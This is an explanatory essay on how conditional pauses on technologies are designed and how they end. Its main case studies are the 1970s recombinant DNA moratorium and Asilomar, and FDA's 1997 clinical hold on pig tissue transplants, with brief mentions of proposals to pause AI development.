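# Conditional pauses on dangerous technologies: what makes them resolve well or badly

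## What is a conditional pause, and what counts as resolving it well?

In June 2020 Amazon stopped police forces from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for one year. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but it named no test that the software or the law had to pass before police could use it again. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021), so it no longer had an end date either.

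A conditional pause halts a defined activity until a stated condition is met. Officials usually call it a moratorium, though they also use that word for halts with no condition. Governments, scientists and companies have often paused work on a technology, usually because they saw both promise and danger in it and wanted time for research, debate or rule-writing. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria, including those on nuclear weapons tests, commercial whaling, human cloning and recombinant DNA research (the joining of genetic material from different species). They found the existing literature "strikingly thin".

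Proposals to limit AI development have renewed interest in conditional pauses, because most treat the limits as temporary but few explain how they would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in eight international treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a country may leave early.

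### Bans, delays and pledges

A ban is permanent. Josh Horton distinguishes bans from moratoria by purpose in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, which discusses proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He writes that people ban what they consider morally impermissible or unacceptably risky, and adopt a moratorium to learn more about a risk or to calm a dispute long enough to reach a bargain. Prainsack similarly notes that in science policy, moratoria tend to appear when nobody objects to the technology in principle.

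A measure called a moratorium can amount to a ban. Horton notes that the conditions for lifting it can be so onerous or vague that nobody could ever meet them, and he cites the moratorium on inheritable gene therapy as one that became a ban in practice. He reads the 2022 proposal for a "non-use agreement" on solar geoengineering the same way. Its proponents described its duration as open to political debate but offered no way to end it.

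*Germline genome editing* defines a moratorium as the suspension of an otherwise permitted activity, either for a fixed term (usually renewable) or until some event occurs, and so treats a permanent or open-ended moratorium as a contradiction in terms. Strictly, only a halt tied to an event is a conditional pause, because a fixed-term delay ends on its date whatever anyone has learned by then. In practice, many halts combine a date with a piece of work that people expect to finish before it. Amazon's original announcement was closer to a plain delay, since Amazon hoped Congress would act within the year but the halt would have ended either way.

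A pledge to pause that names no condition is weaker still, because nothing has stopped yet. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one AI developer's promise of mechanisms to "pause development when necessary" at 25%, because the developer had not specified what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out.

Some pauses also happen without a formal order. In the late 1990s, virologists began to worry that pig organs and cells might carry viruses into human patients. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* describes how Australia's medical research council responded with a five-year moratorium on clinical trials of animal-to-human transplants, while Canada, after a public consultation, ended up with a de facto moratorium. A de facto moratorium typically results from a missing approval or a blocked procedure, and because no one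 issued it, there is no one to ask to lift it.

### The parts of a pause

The *scope* of a pause sets which activities stop and for whom. In 2019, a group of researchers and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The proposal covered implanting edited embryos and making children from edited sperm or eggs, but not laboratory research or editing non-reproductive cells, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains.

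The *lifting condition* is what must be true, or what somebody must have done, before the activity may resume. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such research where it was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the halt would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had led the government to adopt a new policy. This condition is procedural and sets no level of safety that the experiments must reach.

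The *promised work* is the research, review or rule-making that the pause makes time for. In 1974, biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments, partly to allow for a conference to assess the risks, which they held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Katja Grace recounts this history in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015).

Drafters most easily forget to settle who will pay for the work needed to meet a pause's conditions. Advocates of a moratorium on geoengineering commonly want a sound scientific basis before anyone lifts it, yet Herzog and Parson reported in 2016 that research funders, pressed from both sides, had avoided any significant programme. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' review of three case studies, observes that opponents of small geoengineering experiments cite the lack of evidence that the method is safe, and that their opposition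 is the reason the evidence is lacking.

The *decision-maker* is the person or body with the power to declare the condition met. Finke's recommended design for an agreement on AI splits this role between a new organisation, which would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the member states, whose acceptance would be required. Finke expects states to stay away from an agreement that leaves the judgement to outside experts, who may see the risk differently.

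The *deadline* is the date by which somebody must decide. Bird flu researchers gave themselves 60 days when they halted some experiments in 2012, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Scientists Debate How To Conduct Bird Flu Research*.

The *default* is what happens if the deadline passes and nobody decides. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, would lapse unless both governments acted. They renewed it for five years shortly before the deadline, and it has since expired. The 2014 funding pause, by contrast, had no end date, so it would continue if officials did nothing.

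The last part is *how breaches come to light*, which depends heavily on the technology. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear power plant under construction is hard to mistake for anything else, while a data centre that trains a powerful AI system may look much like one that updates a search engine.

### Resolving well and resolving badly

A conditional pause resolves well if the people responsible did the promised work, the decision followed from that work, and the activity did not continue in the meantime through another supplier, country or funder. Whether the activity resumes does not matter, so a permanent prohibition adopted because research found a serious danger is as good a resolution as a resumption allowed because research found none.

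Whether harm followed a pause is weak evidence of how good the decision was. Grace reports that the dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be close to non-existent, so a careless conference would have had much the same safety record as a careful one. She therefore asks separately whether the scientists' predictions were right, whether they were reasonable given the information available at the time, and whether the precautions would have worked had the danger been real. She could conclude only that the precautions would probably have helped somewhat. Scientists developed weakened bacteria that were meant to die if they escaped, but these were hardier than their makers believed.

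Each part of the standard needs a strict reading. Work counts as done only if it bears on the condition for lifting the pause. It also matters who did the work. Grace found that biologists tended to regard their own experiments as safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. A decision follows from the work only if different findings would have led to a different decision. Outsiders can rarely be certain of this, but the decision-maker's written reasons and the order of events help. For example, if officials announced the outcome before the review reported its findings, the review did not cause it.

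Displacement is a matter of degree. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. As Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development*, private funders continued to support the research, and some states funded it themselves to keep researchers from moving abroad. None of the technology bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective, so displacement should count against a pause only if most of the activity moved.

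The standard doesn't measure the harm a pause can cause, so people can keep every promise they made about a pause and still have been wrong to start it or to let it run so long. For example, AI Impacts estimates that human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

Pauses resolve badly in several ways, and the remedies differ. Decision-makers may lift a pause before the required work is done, typically because a set date arrives. Finke adds that developers who expect a time limit to lapse can spend the wait preparing to restart quickly, which may make the end of the pause more dangerous than its beginning.

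Decision-makers may also keep a pause in place after the work has favoured lifting it. Regulators have a reason to do so because, as AI Impacts notes, the public blames them for approvals that go badly and gives them little credit for those that go well. Finke warns that some interested parties will also work to keep a restriction after it has stopped being useful, while others will try to satisfy the letter of a condition and ignore its intent.

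A pause can also drift because nobody decides whether to keep or lift it. Vague conditions make this more likely, because no event forces a decision. Outsiders find it hard to tell drift from a deliberate choice to keep the halt, since they hear nothing in either case.

A pause can also fail less visibly, when the activity resumes under a narrower interpretation of what the pause covers while everyone maintains that the restriction still stands. Sandberg's survey includes a similar case involving an outright ban. States agreed in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people, and some then developed weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment instead, which may partly circumvent the ban.

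Finally, a rival may break the pause. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building, ended after several parties had violated its spirit or its terms and Japan had given notice that it would leave. A broken pause can end badly even for parties that kept to it, since they may have to abandon unfinished work to catch up.

### What past cases can and cannot show

The evidence comes from a few known cases that researchers chose with hindsight, and these cases have no controls. For example, no one can observe what would have happened if biologists had not paused their work in the 1970s. The closest comparisons are between countries that answered the same question differently, as Australia and Canada did over animal transplants, but countries differ in many ways besides their moratoria.

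Grace's study shows both the value and the limits of a single case. She wanted to know whether early work on AI safety was unusually unlikely to succeed, so she listed the features that seemed to make it so, including a novel risk, little feedback and action many years ahead of the danger. She then checked Asilomar against the list, using published histories and her own conversations with participants. As with AI, the risk was novel and hard to assess. But leading scientists in the field backed the effort, and they were dealing with experiments that were already possible and showed no sign of preparing for dangers fifteen years off. She describes the result as one data point and adds that the steps taken around Asilomar met their immediate goals partly because they were "chosen after the fact for being important", which could also be said of most famous pauses.

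AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked broadly for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers gather candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and work through a standard set of questions. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and a longer set that it did not, including airships and fracking.

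The review's main lesson is that social norms, especially when backed by enforceable regulation, can hold back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The author's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public at large. Some companies or governments did stand to gain, but it is unclear how much of the benefit any one of them could have captured. Because the author searched for resisted temptations, the review also cannot show how often people give in.

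Sandberg also included failures, such as Canada's long prohibition of margarine and American export controls on encryption. In his survey, bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when decisions and enforcement happen in one place. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. He also finds that research and commercial use are easier to stop than the technology itself, because researchers and firms mostly want to stay within the law. This last pattern is the most useful for designing a pause, though it too comes from a list that one author assembled.

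Hindsight can also distort in the other direction. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because failed arms control is memorable and weapons that nobody built are mostly forgotten. His list has, by his count, about 160 candidate cases, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and he says many need much more analysis. Motives are especially hard to establish, because a government that dropped a project out of caution may look, decades later, as if it had known the project would never work.

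Most of these studies examine whether people held back, not whether they returned to the question as promised. Herzog and Parson come closer to addressing the second issue. They distinguish moratoria that manage a risk, mark a position in a conflict of principle, or help a negotiation along. Research can end a pause meant to manage a risk, but it has little to offer where the parties disagree about whether the activity is right at all. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, are more skeptical of moratoria in general. They argue that policymakers have often overreacted to reproductive research with a ban or pause when they could have used dialogue or time-limited oversight.

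Case evidence of this kind can show that something is possible and how it came about, but it cannot give a success rate, and the lessons of one case may not apply to the next. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes Asilomar's success to a specific two-step containment strategy and argues that it cannot be transferred to the editing of human embryos, although scientists modelled their 2015 call for a partial ban on Asilomar. When flu researchers announced their 60-day halt, Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium, saw "an amazing similarity" between the two, but other scientists central to the earlier pause did not.

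## How did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research end in working rules?

Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species, became practical to make in the early 1970s. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains the steps. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. Researchers take a plasmid out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme, and mix it with similarly cut DNA from another species. Some plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researchers put these back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both new cells receive a copy. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own.

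With this method biologists could copy a gene until they had enough of it to study. They could also hope to use bacteria to manufacture human proteins. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces that idea to a 1969 research proposal by Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student. By the early 1980s bacteria had produced insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

The fears centred on the host bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* how the alarm began. In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to work with recombinant DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz hoped to grow it in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught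 a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into people. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment that autumn.

At a conference in New Hampshire in 1973, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

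### The letter of July 1974

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Other experiments could continue, but the eleven signatories wanted researchers to weigh carefully any plan to insert DNA from animals, because animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble those of tumour viruses.

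They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. It would oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to stop the new molecules from spreading and write guidelines for laboratories. The signatories called for an international meeting of scientists early in 1975.

The signatories stated their condition for lifting the pause twice, in different terms. Near the start, they asked colleagues to wait until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. At the end, they asked colleagues to wait only for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions, a much weaker condition. They did not name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met. The "or" in the first version mattered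 most, because it allowed the pause to end with safeguards in place even if nobody yet knew how great the danger was.

Nobody could enforce the request, and some scientists resented it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, protested after the version in *Nature* left out a word, making it seem that the signatories wanted to ban his long-running research. Others, such as Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, went further than the signatories had. Curtiss stopped his own experiments of the first type and sent colleagues around the world a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Commercial preparation continued, however, and Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months into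 the pause.

### From one question to four levels

About 150 molecular biologists, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of participants. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

Scientists disagreed about how to end the pause. A working group on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without those restrictions. A working group on animal viruses proposed letting most experiments go ahead under existing rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented because he wanted researchers to wait until they had developed safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell).

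Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, pressed for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Until then the discussion had mostly concerned physical containment, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms. With two kinds of barrier to combine, the participants could ask how much protection each experiment needed and no longer had to decide whether the research as a whole was safe.

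*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the resulting principle that protection should match the estimated risk, start strict and change as knowledge improved. It described four levels of protection.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory, such as lab coats and no eating | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
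| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened bacteria and vectors | Inserting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with genes that could make bacteria more dangerous |

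They still opposed some experiments at any level of containment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product. On animal viruses, the final rule largely matched what Lewis had asked for.

The organisers wrote their draft overnight and presented it to the participants on the last morning. Brenner suggested testing opinion on a plain statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." A show of hands overwhelmingly supported it. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole draft, although Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, protested that he had not seen the final wording. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

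The letter's condition for lifting the pause was only partly met. Nobody had yet evaluated the hazards by experiment. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Some experiments required weakened bacteria that were not ready either, though the participants expected them soon. In practice, the pause on those experiments continued until somebody built the strains. The participants had replaced a single pause with a set of smaller ones, each tied to a specific precaution, which made it easier to check when each could be lifted.

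### A condition of funding

The new NIH committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Writing permanent rules took a year and a half, according to a November 1976 summary by Singer, a co-organiser of the conference. The committee agreed a draft in December 1975, and Fredrickson, by then the director of NIH, invited scientists and members of the public to discuss it at a meeting in February 1976. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

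The 1976 NIH guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The first biological level, EK1, used K-12, a long-established laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved vectors. EK2 and EK3 required strains that had been weakened further, and researchers had to document for the committee that these strains survived poorly. Each permitted kind of experiment required a set combination of the two types of containment, and a few kinds remained forbidden.

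The guidelines were not law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grant-holders, but the guidelines still did not cover research done without federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and none reached the floor of either chamber.

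NIH could still punish researchers who depended on its funding, even if they moved an experiment abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH inquiry found that Cline had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. The penalties affected Cline's existing grants and ability to win new ones for three years.

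Some towns wrote their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a review board studied the matter. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

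### The safety experiments

The safety work had three main strands, and they did not all point the same way.

Curtiss, whose memorandum had urged more caution, led the work to build χ1776, the best-known weakened strain. It was designed to have almost no chance of surviving outside the laboratory. It needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and sunlight and bile acids harmed it. But when Stuart Levy tested such strains in people, they survived at higher levels than their makers had predicted. Other NIH-sponsored studies found that *E. coli* survived better than expected in sewage plants, in air and on laboratory benches. Levy also tested whether the strains passed on their genes, but those tests left out the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population.

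The second strand was expert review. In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether ordinary K-12, without further weakening, could become dangerous. They concluded that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This conclusion drew on existing knowledge of infection and was not entirely new. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid working group's report at Asilomar already contained similar calculations, which the participants had no time to absorb. A partial answer to part of the pause's original question was therefore already available at Asilomar. The Falmouth conclusion covered only one strain, so it offered no assurance about other bacteria that researchers might want to use.

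The third strand of research directly tested the fear that bacteria could deliver a working virus into an animal. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, which made the test sensitive. They inserted its complete DNA into *E. coli* K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for signs of infection. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice. In further tests, some preparations that contained two copies joined end to end did infect mice by injection, though far less effectively than the virus itself.

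Supporters of relaxation stressed that putting the virus in bacteria made it much less infectious in these experiments. Critics answered that the double copies showed a bacterial product could still cause a viral infection. Both descriptions are accurate. The results were good evidence against the worst fear, a gut bacterium that spreads a tumour virus, but they covered only one virus in one host and provided little information about toxin genes.

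### Relaxation in steps

NIH proposed looser rules in September 1977 and issued the final version on 22 December 1978. Fredrickson's advisers held a public meeting in December 1977, and specialists met separately to discuss viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 NIH published a second proposal, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting suggested changes, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. NIH received 170 responses and held a public hearing before it issued the final rules.

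The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those NIH considered least hazardous. It also changed who made the decisions. The national committee, which had begun with 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. Each local biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

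The revision also added a procedure for amending the guidelines, which the 1976 version had lacked. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a procedure did more harm than the strictness of the first rules, because proposals to revise them could look like attempts to break them. Under the new procedure, anyone could suggest a change. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an official then announced the decision. NIH amended the guidelines about every three months until 1982.

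Each round of revisions exempted more experiments or lowered the containment they required. In September 1979 the committee voted for a broad exemption for work with K-12. Around 1980 some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the committee and turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, chose to loosen the rules further but keep the committee. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

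### The dispute over Asilomar as a model

Asilomar's reputation as a model rests on this sequence. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that its name has become a byword for scientists reaching consensus on a thorny topic. Historians and sociologists of science, including Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, have challenged that reputation for decades, and the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 renewed the argument.

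The most basic criticism is that scientists judged their own case. The participants were nearly all molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique, and Berg, whose experiment had first raised concern, chose the guests and chaired the vote. On the third day the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter in which it argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

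Defenders of Asilomar reply that it set only the interim rules, and that the public became involved soon afterwards through the 1976 hearing, Congress, town councils and the enlarged NIH committee. Their best evidence is the Cambridge review board, whose members had no careers in the technique to protect and reached much the same answer as the scientists. But the board started from the NIH guidelines, so its agreement is stronger evidence that those rules were reasonable than that the scientists had asked the right questions.

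Another criticism is that the Berg letter and the Asilomar statement dealt with accidents but left out deliberate misuse, the genetic alteration of people, and the question of who would profit. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, documents that newspapers and scientists had already been debating human genetic engineering for years. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not take part, and argues that his absence weakened the discussion of weapons.

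Defenders of Asilomar's narrow scope can answer that other institutions took up weapons and ethics. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marks both events. In the 1980s the NIH committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy in public. That is a fair answer on ethics, although the review came late. The answer is weaker on weapons, because a treaty between governments did not prompt biologists to consider what their own technique might add to a weapons programme. The narrow scope probably also helped the pause to end, since experiments can show whether a bacterium survives in the gut but cannot settle whether people should alter human genes.

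The criticism most relevant to conditional pauses is that NIH relaxed its rules before the evidence justified it. Wright argues that the expert meetings narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that officials then treated a reassuring answer as if it covered the other risks. The order of events gives the criticism some support. NIH issued its first major relaxation in December 1978, but the NIH team published the polyoma results in March 1979, and NIH proposed its programme of risk-assessment experiments only that April. Opponents of the K-12 exemption could also point to the survival studies, which were less reassuring than the Falmouth consensus.

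Walters replies that the rules were, if anything, slow to change. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that NIH was relaxing them too slowly. Walters puts the total delay to research at two or three years at most and considers much of it prudent. Supporters note that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. That record cannot justify the 1978 decision after the fact, but it suggests the decision did little harm. On the fairest reading, the Falmouth conclusion justified looser rules for K-12, but some later exemptions went ahead despite known gaps in the tests.

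### What made it easier in the 1970s

Several features of the case would be hard to reproduce. The research community was small enough that one conference could gather most of its leaders, many of whom already met every year. Scientists in Europe were organising in parallel, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a standing committee on recombinant DNA that the European Molecular Biology Organization ran from 1975 to 1980. Walters adds that the industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same pace, so a researcher gained little by moving to another country.

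Most of the research money also came from one government. Walters considers this a main reason that researchers complied, because breaking the guidelines put their grants at risk. Even in biology, the government's dominance in funding weakened within a generation. Between 1986 and 1995, American federal spending on health research roughly doubled to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled to $18.6 billion. In a field funded mostly by private companies, the government has no equivalent of NIH grants to withhold.

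There was some commercial pressure, though less than there would be later. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi also finds little evidence that Stanford's patent helped to control the technique, as the university had claimed it would. But by 1983, 51 companies had voluntarily registered biosafety committees with NIH, and some sought its approval before growing bacteria in large volumes. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston area's biotechnology industry, finds that firms and their investors welcomed local rules because these made business predictable, while academics chafed at them.

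Biologists could also make the experiments safer by weakening the organism. This is of little use when the dangerous organism is itself the object of study, as in the later pauses on virus research. The findings also mostly favoured the work the scientists wanted to do. The scientists who had called the pause never faced a finding that a large part of their field must remain off limits, so this case cannot show whether they would have accepted one.

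## How exact must the condition for lifting a pause be?

The scientists at Asilomar ended their pause by matching each kind of experiment to a precaution that an inspector could check. Few later pauses have had conditions that clear. One that did began in October 1997, when American regulators halted transplants of pig tissue into people until companies could test for one family of viruses. Some trials restarted within about three months. By contrast, the organisers of an international summit said in December 2015 that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Eleven years later, nobody can say how close the world is to that consensus.

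### A virus that every pig inherits

Xenotransplantation puts living cells, tissues or organs from animals into people. By late 1997 about 100 patients had received fetal pig brain tissue for Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, or a treatment that exposed their blood plasma to pig liver cells. Surgeons hoped to transplant whole pig organs next, because human organs are scarce.

Every pig carries porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in its DNA. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, write their genes into the cells they infect, and PERVs infected the ancestors of today's pigs. They do pigs no apparent harm, but piglets inherit them, so farmers cannot remove them by raising animals in clean conditions. In March 1997, Robin Weiss's team in London reported that PERVs could infect human cells in the laboratory, though with some difficulty, according to Seachrist's account in a biotechnology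 newspaper.

Transplant patients often take drugs that weaken their immune systems, which might give a pig virus time to adapt and spread to other people. The CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* compares this risk to that of HIV, which people passed on for years before doctors recognised it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put all trials of pig tissue on hold on 16 October 1997. According to the guideline, companies had to develop sensitive and specific tests for infectious porcine endogenous retrovirus (PERV) in the tissue before transplanting it. They also had to be able to screen and follow up patients afterwards, and to write consent forms explaining what the laboratory finding might mean for a recipient.

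A company could do each of these things, and FDA could check that it had. At a government workshop that July, scientists had concluded that they could not estimate the likelihood of infection, and that small controlled trials were one way to learn more. FDA therefore made the restart depend on whether a company would detect an infection, rather than on proof that PERV would never infect a patient, which nobody could have supplied. Officials still had to use judgement, since the published requirements gave no figure for how sensitive a test must be.

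### The rules of a clinical hold

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. Before starting a trial, the company or institution responsible for it, called the sponsor, must apply to FDA. The trial may begin if FDA raises no objection within 30 days, according to *SOPP 8201*, FDA's procedure for biological products.

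Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, FDA tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a clinical hold. FDA may order the hold by telephone, but its *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* commits it to explaining its reasons in writing within 30 days and identifying the studies affected. During a hold, no new patients may receive the treatment, and those already in the trial usually have to stop, although FDA can let them continue if the likely benefit outweighs the risk.

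The sponsor then answers each objection. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998), issued more than a year after the pig hold, requires officials to reply in writing within 30 calendar days of receiving a complete response. They can continue the hold if an objection remains unresolved or if they find a new problem in the response, so the list of conditions can grow. The trial cannot resume until FDA gives permission. If the hold lasts more than a year, the application may become inactive, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024).

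Few pauses have rules this complete. The deadline is especially unusual because it binds the official who decides. A sponsor that has done the required work knows who will judge it and when a decision is due, and receives written reasons if the answer is no.

### Restarting before the evidence was in

In December 1997 the FDA asked an advisory panel whether to lift the hold. None of the roughly 100 patients had tested positive for PERV, but those tests checked blood cells for the virus's genetic material, and some common human viruses can be detected only through antibodies. Researchers did not yet have an antibody test for PERV or an animal in which to study whether the virus caused disease.

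Ronald Desrosiers, a Harvard microbiologist on the panel, said that for all anyone knew, all the patients might be infected, and that he would not transplant tissue carrying a known infectious agent. Hugh Auchincloss, the surgeon who chaired the panel, did not want to deny patients something useful when the danger was uncertain. Kathryn Zoon, who ran FDA's biologics centre, called the dilemma a chicken-and-egg problem, in which officials could wait for data or allow the trials that would produce it. Most of the panel favoured letting some trials proceed while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated.

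By the following month, FDA was lifting the hold trial by trial. A Massachusetts company, Diacrin, was again transplanting pig nerve cells, according to Seachrist's report of a government conference in January 1998. At the conference, the surgeon Fritz Bach argued for a wider moratorium. He compared xenotransplantation to vaccination in reverse, because it offers a benefit to one patient while putting the population at risk, and concluded that the public should first have a way to consent. Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute agreed with Bach's analysis but saw no need to stop trials to hold a public discussion.

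The largest study of exposed patients appeared in August 1999, well after the restart. In *Search for cross-species transmission of porcine endogenous retrovirus in patients*, Paradis and colleagues (1999) tested samples from 160 people who had received living pig tissue up to 12 years earlier. They checked for the virus in blood serum, its DNA in blood cells, and antibodies, and found no evidence of infection in any patient. The Indian Transplant Newsletter's *No infection in humans from pig virus* (2000) adds that 36 of the patients had taken drugs that suppress immunity, which should have made infection easier. Another 23 still had pig cells in their blood, according to *Endogenous viruses and xenotransplants, research*, a set of lecture notes.

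The result was reassuring about the treatments these people had received, which included pig skin for burns, pancreatic cells, and passing blood through a pig spleen or kidney outside the body. But none of the patients was living with a whole pig organ. The study was also retrospective, so the researchers could test only the people they could find. The investigators came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and from Imutran, a company that was developing pig organs and stood to gain from a negative result.

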